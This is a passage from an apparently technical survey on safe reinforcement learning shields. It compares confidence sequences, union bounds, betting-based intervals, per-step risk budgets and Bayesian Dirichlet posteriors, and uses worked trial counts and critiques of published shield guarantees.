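(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

At n = 157 the left side is 158 × 0.000318, or 0.0503. At n = 158 it is 159 × 0.000302, or 0.0481, so the shield needs 158 trials without a slip, a little over half as many as with the union bound. If one slip occurs, it needs 210 trials in all, compared with 93 for a single preset check.

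The designers choose how to spread the initial money before seeing the data. The spread resembles a Bayesian prior, but the guarantee holds for the true q whatever spread they choose, and the choice affects only the number of trials needed. Putting everything on θ = 0, the belief that slips never happen, would bring the requirement back to 59 trials, even with a check after each one. Frequent checking therefore doesn't require more trials in itself. The extra trials are needed to allow for various numbers of slips. With everything on θ = 0, the first slip would lose all the money, and the shield could never clear the action after that. If the designers put half the money on θ = 0 and spread the other half evenly, 72 slip-free trials are enough, and with one slip the requirement is 226 instead of 210. This split is a good choice where an action is probably harmless.

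### Stitched bounds and other bets

The mixture above uses the exact probabilities of coin tosses. Howard and colleagues work with much weaker assumptions, and they give formulas for the width of the interval. One of their methods, stitching, divides the run into periods that grow by a constant factor, for example from 100 to 200 trials, then from 200 to 400. Within each period it uses a straight line that the accumulated error is unlikely ever to cross, of a kind derived in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018). A union bound then divides δ over the periods. Since there are far fewer periods than trials, the union bound wastes much less than in the list argument. A smooth curve above the lines gives the final formula. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it works out as

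k/n ± 0.85 × √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n )

Because of the ln ln(2n) term, the width shrinks at the rate given by the law of the iterated logarithm, and no confidence sequence can do better in the long run. Mixtures with a smooth spread of money have ln n in place of ln ln n, so they are eventually wider. Howard and colleagues still prefer them for most purposes. In their comparison, a mixture tuned to a sample size of 300 stayed narrower than the stitched bound over about three orders of magnitude. Tuning has only a modest effect. At a hundred times the sample size that a mixture is tuned for, its width relative to the standard error was only about 20% greater than at its best point.

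For a shield, the treatment of rare events matters more than the choice between ln n and ln ln n. The one-sided stitched formula needs about 1,570 trials without a slip to bring its upper limit below the 5% threshold because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it allows for outcomes that vary as much as a fair coin's. Howard and colleagues also offer a stitched formula that estimates the variation from the data. After n trials without a slip, its upper limit is about 14.9/n, which falls below 5% after 299 trials.

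Their simulations show the same pattern in 1,000 runs of 100,000 trials each, with an event probability of 1%. The Hoeffding-type sequence was far too wide, while a coin-toss mixture adapted to the rarity of the event. Inserting the estimated variance into a formula meant for a known variance gave narrow intervals, but these excluded the true value too often.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas start from the bets themselves. To test a candidate value m for the average of outcomes X₁, X₂, … between 0 and 1, the program multiplies its wealth after each outcome by

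1 + λᵢ (Xᵢ − m)

where λᵢ sets the direction and size of the bet. The program may choose λᵢ in the light of all earlier outcomes, as long as it can't lose more than it has. If m is the true average, the expected factor is 1 for every λᵢ, so the game is fair however cleverly the program plays. They prove that every fair game of this kind for a bounded average has this form. Their preferred version, the hedged capital process, splits the money between bets that the average is higher than m and bets that it is lower, and adjusts the size of the bets to the variance observed so far.

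The uniform mixture is one of these betting strategies. Before each trial, it bets as though the probability of a slip were (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of slips in the n trials so far. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2022) reports that Ville described the wealth from this strategy in 1939.

*Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) calculates how long a test must take in an unfavourable but possible case, and the possible gain from better bets follows from this. With Hoeffding-type bets, the time is proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap between the candidate value and the observed average. With bets of the form above, capped at about half the gambler's wealth, it is proportional to 1/g. In the slip example, where g = 5%, the first formula gives a minimum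 of 600 trials, the same as Hoeffding's inequality at a preset count, and the second gives 114. With a threshold of 1%, the second minimum rises only to about 593.

Betting helps most with quantities that have many possible values, such as fuel use or the distance to an obstacle. The transitions in an interval MDP are yes-or-no events (the agent either lands in s′ or it doesn't), and for these the uniform mixture already does nearly as well as betting can. In simulations, the hedged intervals were about as wide as those from the simpler methods for fair coin tosses, but clearly narrower for skewed data with low variance.

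Clinical trials use group-sequential methods, which are designed for a few looks at the data. Howard and colleagues note that these give tighter intervals than their own. But these methods depend on exact distributions or normal approximations for each batch of data, and they don't support continuous monitoring. They are of little use for a shield if no one can predict how many trials an update will contain.

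### Several next states and many actions

An action usually has more than two possible outcomes. The simplest extension treats each next state as a separate yes-or-no event and divides δ among them. For the drone, which can end up at a building, in a gusty cell or in a calm one, this raises the number of trials from 158 to 182 for a 5% upper bound on the probability of hitting the building.

Alternatively, the program can test all the probabilities of an action together. With m possible next states, observed k₁, …, kₘ times, an even spread of money over all probability distributions q₁, …, qₘ gives the wealth

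Mₙ(q₁, …, qₘ) = (m − 1)! × k₁! × … × kₘ! / ( (n + m − 1)! × q₁^k₁ × … × qₘ^kₘ )

For m = 2, this reduces to the earlier formula. The distributions for which Mₙ stays below 1/δ form a set with a curved boundary, so finding the worst case requires a general convex optimisation method instead of the simple filling procedure for intervals. The ambiguity set as a whole remains rectangular.

A model with many state-action pairs has one such game for each pair, all running at once. The wealth in a pair's game changes only when the agent tries that pair, so the order in which the agent visits the pairs does not affect the fairness of any game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's results hold even against an opponent who picks each outcome's distribution after seeing all the earlier outcomes and the gambler's next bet, provided that the distribution's average stays the same. A learning agent has less power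 than this opponent because it can only choose which game to play next.

With 1,000 pairs, each pair gets δ/1,000. If each has one unknown slip probability, the shield clears an action once

(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 1,000

At n = 305 the left side is 306 × 1.606 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0000491, just below the limit of 0.00005. At n = 304 it is 0.0000516, still above the limit. The table gives the number of slip-free trials for each method.

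| | One unknown probability | 1,000 state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One check at a preset count | 59 | 194 |
| Union bound over all counts | 290 | 441 |
| Uniform mixture | 158 | 305 |

Most of the increase from 59 to 305 trials comes from covering 1,000 pairs, which takes 194 trials per action even if the bound is checked only once, at a preset count. Keeping the bound valid throughout the run adds 111 trials per action, or 57%. In larger models, a confidence sequence adds a smaller percentage, because the number of pairs accounts for more of the total.

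### One error budget for every shield in the run

If the confidence sequences for all state-action pairs share δ in this way, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true MDP stays in the ambiguity set throughout the run. The argument of the previous section then applies to every shield the program computes. The program can therefore recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes or after every step without using more of the error budget.

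The data can also determine when the shield is updated, for example after a near miss. Howard and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds at any random time, including one chosen afterwards. If investigators always examine the last update before the first crash, the probability that the model from that update excludes the truth is still at most δ.

Since all the sets contain the true model, so does their overlap. A program may therefore keep only the models that lie in every set so far. The ambiguity set then never grows, the worst-case risks never rise, and the shield never has to forbid an action it has already allowed. However, the overlap may become empty. Either the confidence bound has then failed, which happens with probability at most δ, or the environment has changed, perhaps because a rotor has worn out. Howard and colleagues regard such drift as the likely explanation. The program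 could discard the old data, but the shield would then lose almost all its knowledge of the model at once. Where drift is plausible, Howard and colleagues recommend not intersecting the sets. That avoids empty sets, but it doesn't restore the shield's guarantee, because the counts still mix trials from before and after the change.

### A case in point

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues updates in this way. In a run of 10,000 episodes with the default settings, the program estimates the model ten times, the first time without any data. One of the estimators they test builds its intervals with Hoeffding's inequality. It divides δ, which is 10% in their experiments, by the number of unknown transitions and uses the resulting error probability in full again at every update. They write that the interval MDP then contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ.

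This is correct for a single model with visit counts fixed in advance. A simulator that tried every action a set number of times would meet that condition. In the adaptive loop, the counts depend on earlier outcomes and earlier shields, so Hoeffding's inequality alone doesn't justify the claim even for one update. The claim also doesn't extend to the whole run. Even if the counts were fixed, the union bound over the nine updates that use data would only limit the total error probability to 90%.

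The true figure is probably far lower, because successive updates share most of their data and Hoeffding's intervals are much wider than necessary for rare events. Brorholt and colleagues don't present the method as a guarantee for the whole run, and they use a different estimator by default, which has no finite-sample guarantee. But anyone who wants to state a confidence level for every shield in such a run needs a different interval.

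The change would be small. If a model has 1,000 unknown transitions, δ = 10%, and the agent has tried an action 1,000 times, Hoeffding's interval for each of that action's transitions is the observed frequency plus or minus 7.0 percentage points. A union bound over all counts widens this margin to 11.0 points, while the stitched formula widens it to only 8.6. With the stitched formula, the intervals at all updates are simultaneously correct with probability at least 90%, however the agent collected its data.

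## How many violations can a run contain when the guarantee holds?

If the true MDP stays in the ambiguity set throughout a run, every shield in the run meets its threshold, but the run can still contain many violations. If each shield limits the violation probability of a whole episode to p = 5%, a run of 10,000 episodes can contain 500 violations on average, and one run in twenty can contain more than 536 by chance.

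### From two probabilities to a number of accidents

The designers can't tell whether the true MDP really is in the set, so a forecast of accidents has to include δ. In the worst case, the agent is certain to violate the specification whenever the set excludes the true MDP. The probability of a violation in any given episode is therefore at most

δ + (1 − δ) × p

If δ and p are both 5%, this comes to 9.75%, or 975 expected violations in 10,000 episodes. The error budget δ accounts for 500 of them and p for 475. The violations that p permits occur in almost every run, while those that δ permits all fall in the one run in twenty whose model is wrong, where every episode may end in a violation. With probability at least 90%, a single run will contain no more than 536 violations, which allows 5% for model error and 5% for bad luck.

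Many applications can't tolerate hundreds of accidents. The table applies the slip example to stricter guarantees, assuming that the agent takes the risky action once per episode and that the shield checks its bound once, at a preset count.

| Promise for 10,000 episodes | p per episode | Trials without a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 500 violations on average | 5% | 59 |
| 50 violations on average | 0.5% | 598 |
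| 5 violations on average | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 5% chance of any violation | 0.0005% | about 600,000 |

The last row divides a 5% cap evenly among the run's episodes, so each episode has a threshold of 0.000005. Gathering the evidence for one action then takes sixty times as many trials as the run has episodes. If the shield checks after every trial, the uniform mixture needs about 3.6 million trials, and the version that puts half its weight on slips never happening needs about 738,000.

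Even 600,000 trials don't guarantee that the probability of any violation in the run is at most 5%, because the bound is δ plus the sum of the episode thresholds, which is 10% here. To bring the bound down to 5%, δ and the thresholds must add up to 5%. An equal split requires about 1.48 million trials, while 1% for δ and 4% for the thresholds requires about 1.15 million. The uneven split needs fewer trials because the number of trials is proportional to ln(1/δ) and to 1/p, so it is less sensitive to δ than to p. Making δ ten times smaller, from 5% to 0.5%, takes 77% more trials, but making p ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

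### Risk that builds up within an episode

These figures assume that p limits the risk of a whole episode. Shields that check each step separately without counting past risk, such as the one by Brorholt and colleagues, don't ensure this, which is why a 10% threshold allowed a 34% risk in the earlier chain of four states. With such a shield, 10,000 episodes at p = 5% may contain far more than 500 violations, even if the model is exact.

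A shield that remembers the past can prevent this, but memory isn't always enough. Heck and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with an example in which the threshold is 50% and chance sends the agent to a left or right state with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that leads to disaster. An agent that takes the disastrous action only in the left state meets the threshold exactly, and so does one that takes it only in the right state. The shield sees only the state the agent has reached, not what the agent would have done in the other, so a shield that allows both of these agents must also allow one that takes the disastrous action in either state and is therefore certain to reach disaster.

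The shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst and is always safe, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield with no tolerance for risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks all but the safest actions once the risk taken on the observed path exceeds the threshold. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weaker. A third kind commits to its decisions, so once it has allowed the disastrous action in the left state, it blocks that action in the right one. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from logged histories. The shields stay safe as they become more permissive, though they may need a great many histories. All of these methods assume that the MDP is known.

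### Step budgets that sum to ε

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses simpler accounting. The agent has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which tries only to stay safe. At step t, the shield calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the episode. It allows the action if this probability is below a step budget εₜ, and otherwise lets the backup policy choose. If the step budgets sum to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε, the theorem guarantees that the episode's violation probability is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes.

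This is because most violations follow at least one task action. If the last task action came at step t, only the backup policy acted between it and the violation, and the probability of such a violation is below εₜ. These probabilities sum to less than ε over all steps.

The sum leaves out violations that happen before the task policy first acts. Their probability can be as high as the backup policy's starting risk, so the correct limit is that risk plus ε. Suppose taking off carries an unavoidable 4% risk of a crash and hovering afterwards is safe. With ε = 5% over 100 steps, the limit is 0.05% per step. The backup policy handles the take-off, and the task policy may then take 99 risks of almost 0.05% each. The total risk exceeds 8%, although every condition of the theorem holds. Designers can fix this by subtracting the starting risk from ε before dividing it among the steps. The theorem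 is correct as stated when the agent starts in a state where the backup policy carries no risk.

Dividing ε among the steps is a practical problem. In the four-state chain with ε = 10%, an even split gives each step 2.5%, so the shield never allows the 10% action, although taking it once would be acceptable. For episodes without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), with t starting at zero. The first step then receives 61% of the total and the hundredth receives 0.006%.

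They consider the even split too cautious in general and prefer to keep a running balance of the risk still allowed. Subtracting an action's entire future risk from the balance would count that risk twice, because it would be subtracted again when the danger arrived. They therefore subtract only the immediate risk and rescale the remainder to be conditional on the agent surviving. If the balance is 5% and an action has an immediate risk of 1%, the new balance is (5% − 1%)/99%, or about 4.04%.

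This rule can allow too much risk if every possible next state receives the same balance. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a harmless cell or to a cell where even the backup policy has an 8% risk. The action's total risk is 4%, so a balance of 5% covers it, and the balance stays at 5% because nothing can go wrong immediately. In the harmless cell, the agent may then take an action with almost 5% risk, which brings the total to about 6.5%. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by giving each next state its own balance. Goodall and Belardinelli object that separate balances make the learning problem harder. In a video-streaming task that required 96% safety, a shield with separate balances reached 99.0%, while Goodall and Belardinelli's shield earned more reward and reached 95.1%, which is short of the requirement by less than the measurement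 error.

In *RECREG*, ε applies to one episode. The same reasoning can cap the risk over a whole run if each episode receives a share of one total. If the run's length is unknown, the shares have to shrink towards zero. With a 5% cap and the series above, the 10,000th episode gets a threshold of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing that the risk is below that threshold would take nearly ten billion trials without a violation.

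The probabilities of model error also add up over a run. When Goodall and Belardinelli's shield learns the transition probabilities, their second theorem subtracts an error probability δₜ from the confidence for each step. The theorem sets δₜ to 2δ, so with δ = 1% it gives no guarantee after 50 steps. A shield that calculates every risk from one ambiguity set doesn't need to add up these probabilities, because a single δ covers all the steps. Adding them is appropriate if the shield estimates each risk from a separate batch of simulated futures.

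### Safe at every time step

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, define a guarantee for the whole run that sounds stronger than it is. They call an algorithm δ-safe if

Pr( C(πₜ) ≤ d at every time step t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where πₜ is the policy in use at step t, C(πₜ) is its long-run average cost per step and d is the limit. With several kinds of cost, all the limits must hold.

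The algorithm assumes that the designers know the transition probabilities but not the costs, as with a Mars rover that moves predictably over terrain of unknown danger. Each episode begins with a fixed number of steps under a safe baseline policy. The algorithm then computes an upper bound on the cost of every action in every state and finds the most promising policy whose average cost meets the limit under those bounds. It runs this policy for a period that grows from episode to episode. The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound over all states, actions and times. With probability at least 1 − δ, no true cost ever exceeds its bound, so every policy the algorithm computes meets the limit.

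The words "at every time step" refer to the policies, not to what happens to the agent. If a violation has a cost of 1 and d is 5%, a δ-safe algorithm may cause a violation in one step out of twenty for as long as it runs. The rate may be even higher over a finite stretch, because C is the average a policy would reach if the agent followed it forever.

A limit on expected cost can also hold when individual runs exceed it. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) attaches a running allowance for expected cost to each state, without learning a model of the environment. The strength of its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned function estimates the lowest achievable cost. In the paper's introductory example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The policy's average cost is exactly 0.5, but one of its possible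 paths exceeds the limit.

### Certifying a shield on separate data

All these guarantees except the last depend on a model, which has to be accurate wherever the agent might go. Testing a finished policy directly can take much less data. If the policy completes 59 independent episodes without a violation, its violation probability per episode is below 5% with 95% confidence, however many states the environment has. By comparison, a model with 1,000 unknown transitions needed 194 slip-free trials of each action. But the test covers only that policy, and somebody has to run it before knowing whether it is safe.

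A shield permits many policies, so running one of them for 59 episodes can't certify the shield. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) still use a model, but they certify each new shield on data not used to design it. They assume a linear MDP, in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Their shield protects a set of states from which some policy can keep the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

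The program searches for this set in one dataset. It starts with all the states that meet the specification and repeatedly removes those that fail a cautious test, until no more fail. The search favours sets that look safe in that dataset, so a confidence bound for a set chosen beforehand doesn't apply to the result. The program therefore freezes the set and repeats the test once on a second, independent dataset. If every state passes, the new shield replaces the old one. With probability at least η, a set that passes has the required property.

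To be independent, the certification data must come from a separate copy of the environment, with fresh starts, its own random seed and a fixed policy. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their argument no longer applies directly if this policy depends on the current shield. The shield therefore can't simply protect the agent while it collects this data, and any accidents during collection add to those in training.

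Each update also needs a new batch of data, and the guarantee covers one update at a time. With η = 95%, the union bound shows only that the probability of at least one wrong certificate in ten updates is at most 50%. Hashimoto and colleagues leave the accounting across updates to future work, although it would work to give each successive update a smaller share of the total allowed error probability, as is done for confidence sequences. The risk to the agent also accumulates, because in the version they write out for online use, the shield looks one step ahead and ε applies to each step. With ε = 1%, the agent could leave the protected set within 100 steps with a probability of up to 63%.

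One test of the shield used a car that must gather speed in a valley to climb out, with 30 random seeds for each of two learning algorithms. The shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 to all 30 with each algorithm. The number of runs in which the car ever reached its goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. The shield clearly helped, but the test provides little evidence about the certificate, because the car's movements are deterministic and the program set the width of its confidence bounds with a tuning parameter.

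### Testing each new policy before its first use

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, certify a policy without running it in the real environment. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a safe baseline policy that already operates there and uses a simulator, which may be inaccurate, to produce a candidate replacement. Its test estimates the candidate's cost from the baseline's recorded runs, giving more weight to runs that the candidate is more likely to produce than the baseline. If the baseline turns left half the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time, each left turn multiplies the run's weight by 1.2. The expected value of the weighted average cost is the candidate's true cost.

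A betting confidence sequence turns these weighted costs into an upper bound, and the program deploys the candidate as soon as the bound falls below the cost limit.

To cover an endless series of tests, Tangri and Calliess divide a total error budget α into shares of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes its test, the next test can reuse its share, because a correct decision uses none of the budget and after a wrong one the guarantee has already failed. When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same records. With probability at least 1 − α, minus an allowance for error about the first policy, no policy the system ever deploys exceeds the limit.

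An endless guarantee is practical here because the shrinking shares limit certification errors, and the data needed grow only with the logarithm of 1/α. Capping violations over an endless run would require p itself to shrink. This guarantee is weaker, because "safe" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. In one test task, a walk across a frozen lake, each icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 1.4 per run of 100 steps. A policy exactly at that limit would touch at least 11,000 icy tiles in the 800,000 real steps that the method used on average.

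The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Costs have a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed a known cap.
- The simulator's candidates don't depend on the current baseline's records or test results.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The real environment doesn't change, and its runs are independent.

Because of the weights, the test needs many runs. In a task with a running robot, the cost limit was 5, but a single weighted cost could reach about 272. Tangri and Calliess derive a formula by which a candidate with an expected cost of 3 needs at least 800 runs of 1,000 steps on average to pass at an error level of 5%. They keep candidates close to the baseline to limit the spread of the weights, but this also limits how much each update can improve the policy.

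The experiments tested the method on three simulated tasks with 20 seeds each, using deliberately optimistic simulators and a total error allowance of 10%. The method stayed within this allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method that also tests policies before deployment was safe but hardly improved. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm a 10% limit with 95% confidence, since even 20 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 14%.

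The weights exceeded their cap in practice. The program cut off weights above about 2.7, which makes candidates look safer than they are. The average weight would be 1 without cutting, but it was 0.98 on the frozen lake, 0.92 in a navigation task and 0.80 for the running robot. If the robot's shortfall of 0.20 were the same at every step, then under the paper's formula the test could understate its cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, but the evidence of safety for that task comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

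## What does a shield based on a Bayesian posterior compute?

The guarantees described so far need no prior. A Bayesian shield uses a posterior over the transition probabilities to compute a posterior distribution for each action's violation probability. To decide whether to allow an action, the shield must reduce this distribution to a single number and compare it with the threshold p. In the slip example, two common choices of this number give different results under the same prior: one allows the action after 18 trials without a slip, and the other only after 58.

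### Updating by counting

For an action with m possible next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter for each next state, α₁, …, αₘ, and gives the transition probabilities q₁, …, qₘ a density proportional to

q₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × qₘ^(αₘ − 1)

If the data contain k₁, …, kₘ transitions to these states, the probability of the data is proportional to q₁^k₁ × … × qₘ^kₘ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, so the exponents add and the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α₁ + k₁, …, αₘ + kₘ. After each transition, the program only has to add 1 to the parameter of the state where the agent landed. With two next states, the Dirichlet distribution is a beta distribution.

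When the drone flies north, it ends up at a building, in a gusty cell or in a calm one. The prior is uniform if all three parameters start at 1. If 100 trials then lead to the building 2 times, to the gusty cell 15 times and to the calm cell 83 times, the parameters become 3, 16 and 84, and their total α₀ is 103. The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the total, so the mean for the building is 3/103, or 2.9%. If the next trial leads to the building, the building's parameter rises to 4 and its mean to 3.8%.

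The posterior variance of a transition probability is

αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

After the first 100 trials, the standard deviation for the building is 1.6 percentage points. Ten times as many trials with the same proportions would reduce it to about 0.5 points.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, write the posterior mean as a weighted average:

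posterior mean = n₀/(n₀ + n) × prior guess + n/(n₀ + n) × observed frequency

Here n is the number of real trials, and n₀, the sum of the prior's parameters, acts as the number of imaginary trials. The drone's uniform prior counts as three imaginary trials, one for each outcome. Most methods keep a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, though *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) pools the counts of transitions that share the same probability.

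### From models to the risk of an action

A posterior over transition probabilities implies a posterior over risk, because each model gives the action a violation probability. The most direct way to estimate this distribution is to draw, say, 10,000 models from the posterior, calculate the action's risk in each and sort the results in ascending order. The average approximates the posterior mean of the risk, and the 9,500th value approximates its 95% quantile, the level that the risk stays below with 95% posterior probability.

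Suppose the violation probabilities from the building, the gusty cell and the calm cell are 1, 0.10 and 0.01, as in the earlier example. With the parameters 3, 16 and 84, the posterior mean of the drone's risk is 5.3%, and the 95% quantile is about 8%. The observed frequencies alone give a risk of 4.3%.

When the action leads to further choices, the program also has to fix what the agent does next and use that same continuation in all the sampled models. Suppose the agent will reach a fork where one path is harmless and the other has a 10% risk, and the data don't show which is which. Every sampled model contains a harmless path, so if the program chose the safest continuation separately in each model, it would calculate a risk of zero. But the agent doesn't know which model is true, so its expected risk is 5% whichever path it picks.

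### Mean or quantile

In the slip example, if the prior on the slip probability q is uniform and n trials pass without a slip, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1. Its mean is 1/(n + 2), and the posterior probability that q exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

A shield that bounds the mean allows the action once 1/(n + 2) ≤ 0.05, which takes 18 trials, while one that bounds the 95% quantile waits until 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05, which takes 58. After 18 trials, the posterior probability that the true risk is above the threshold is still 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and the 95% quantile is 14.6%.

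Given the prior, the posterior mean is exactly the probability that the next trial will produce a slip, so it is enough for someone who cares only about the expected number of accidents. But like any point estimate, it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. With a uniform prior, 18 trials without a slip and 1,998 trials with 99 slips both give a posterior mean of 5%. In the first case, the posterior probability that the true risk exceeds 10% is 13.5%. In the second, it is practically zero, and the 95% quantile is about 5.8%.

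The mode, or most probable value, is even weaker. Under a uniform prior, it equals the observed frequency, so it is zero after the first trial and stays there until a slip occurs. Galesloot and colleagues use a Dirichlet mode only as the point estimate inside their Hoeffding intervals. Brorholt and colleagues also use a Dirichlet mode in one of their estimators, where the prior supplies the imaginary observations mentioned earlier.

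The quantile rule accounts for uncertainty, but it still depends on the prior. It requires about as many trials as the Clopper-Pearson bound (58 versus 59) only because the prior is uniform. If the prior is instead equivalent to 100 trials with one slip, the probability that q exceeds 5% starts at 0.6%, and the shield allows the action before any real trials.

### A Bayesian shield step by step

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes an early method of this kind, which kept Dirichlet counts but used only a point estimate of each action's risk. It made the agent more cautious in unfamiliar states by looking further ahead and permitting fewer actions. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) objected that an agent relying on expected risk alone may prefer an action that looks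 slightly safer but whose risk is much less certain. Their shield therefore also uses the posterior variance.

The agent can see which states within a certain distance are unsafe. For each available action, the program estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps. It uses the recursive equations for a known MDP, with the posterior means in place of the true transition probabilities. It assumes that, after the first action, the agent will follow the policy with the lowest risk under those means. The result is the estimated mean risk, R.

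With that policy fixed, the m-step risk is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. To find out how uncertain it is, the program replaces the polynomial with a straight-line approximation around the posterior means:

risk ≈ R + the sum over all transition probabilities of (slope × deviation from the posterior mean)

The slope is the derivative of the risk with respect to that probability. The deviations average to zero, so the approximation has mean R. Its variance V follows from the slopes and the Dirichlet variances and covariances.

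The program then needs a bound on the risk that holds with a required posterior probability C. Cantelli's inequality provides one for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The probability of exceeding the mean by λ or more is at most V/(V + λ²). Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the bound

Φ = R + √( V × C/(1 − C) )

The shield allows every action for which Φ is at most a fixed limit. If no action qualifies, it allows only those with the lowest mean risk R, regardless of their variance. Among the allowed actions, the agent tends to choose those with the highest estimated reward.

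Two of these steps are approximations. R is the exact posterior mean of the risk under the chosen policy as long as the agent can't use the same action in the same state twice within m steps. Otherwise, R may be slightly off, because both uses depend on the same unknown probabilities. The variance can be off by more. Suppose an accident requires two slips in a row, in different states, and each slip probability has the posterior from 18 trials without a slip. The straight-line approximation then understates the standard deviation of the risk by 17%.

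Cantelli's inequality is guaranteed for the true mean and variance, so Φ is only an approximate bound when it is computed from approximate values. The inequality is loose, so the bound will often hold despite these errors, but there is no proof that it always does. In the slip example, where the mean and variance are exact, the number of trials depends on the rule as follows.

| Rule, with a uniform prior | Slip-free trials needed for p = 5% |
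|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 18 |
| Cantelli bound, C = 50% | 38 |
| Exact 95% quantile | 58 |
| Cantelli bound, C = 80% | 58 |
| Cantelli bound, C = 95% | 105 |

Mitta and colleagues make the required confidence C a function C(n) that falls to zero as n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state, grows. They argue that the agent may have to try less certain actions to find the best policy. But as C(n) approaches zero, Φ approaches R, and the shield becomes one that bounds the posterior mean. In confidence-set terms, the error budget rises towards 100%.

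C(n) depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action. If the agent visits a state a thousand times and always chooses the same action, the shield has no data on the other actions there, but it still evaluates them at almost zero confidence, using only their prior means.

A theorem in the paper shows that R converges to the true risk and that V correctly describes the error in the limit. The theorem assumes that the agent tries every reachable state and action infinitely often, but a shield that permanently blocks some actions prevents this. The theorem also doesn't bound the error after a finite number of trials.

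### Crossing a slippery bridge

The main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. The chosen action succeeds 96% of the time, and otherwise one of the other four happens at random. The shield looks two steps ahead.

Mitta and colleagues compared three priors. The uniform prior gave each of the five outcomes a parameter of 1, so the expected chance of the intended outcome was 20%. The weakly informative prior raised the intended outcome's parameter to 12, which made the chance 75%. The strongly informative prior raised it to 96, which made the chance 96%, the true value. The table shows averages over ten agents. Episodes that reached the 400-step limit count as neither unsafe nor successful.

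| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Unsafe episodes | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uniform | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Weakly informative | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Strongly informative | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Strongly informative | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| No shield, penalty for accidents | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With the uniform prior, the stricter limit raised the share of episodes with accidents from 11% to 28%. Mitta and colleagues attribute this to the fallback. When the agent first comes within sight of an unsafe cell, every action appears to have a risk above 1%, so the shield allows only the actions with the lowest mean risk. All the actions look equally risky, so the agent picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, the update makes that action look safer than the others, and from then on the shield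 allows only that action there.

If one neighbouring cell is unsafe, each action starts with an estimated one-step risk of 1/5. After the agent has stayed in place once without an accident, the estimate for staying falls to 1/6, while the estimate for moving away remains 1/5. The agent would have to stay about 95 times without an accident before the posterior mean risk of staying fell to 1%. In one run, the agent chose to stay on its first visit to a cell near the edge and kept staying until a slip moved it to another cell. If one of the four other outcomes leads to an unsafe cell, one slip in four ends in an accident.

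The weakly informative prior produced fewer accidents than the accurate, strongly informative one because it overestimated the chance of each unintended outcome, at 6.25% instead of the true 1%. Under the weakly informative prior, moving next to an unsafe cell and then away again has a two-step risk of about 0.75 × 6.25%, or 4.7%, so the shield blocks the move. Under the strongly informative prior, the same plan has a risk of 0.96 × 1%, just below the limit. The shield allows it once C(n) is close to zero, and Mitta and colleagues found that the agent regularly walked along the edge. The limit applies to two steps at a time, so the accidents that accumulated over hundreds of episodes don't show that the shield's risk estimates were wrong.

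How well the weakly informative prior worked also depended on the task. When the researchers added diagonal moves, which raised the number of actions to nine, agents with this prior and a 1% limit crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes and had 14.5 accidents. With the strongly informative prior, they crossed 391.7 times and had 15.4 accidents.

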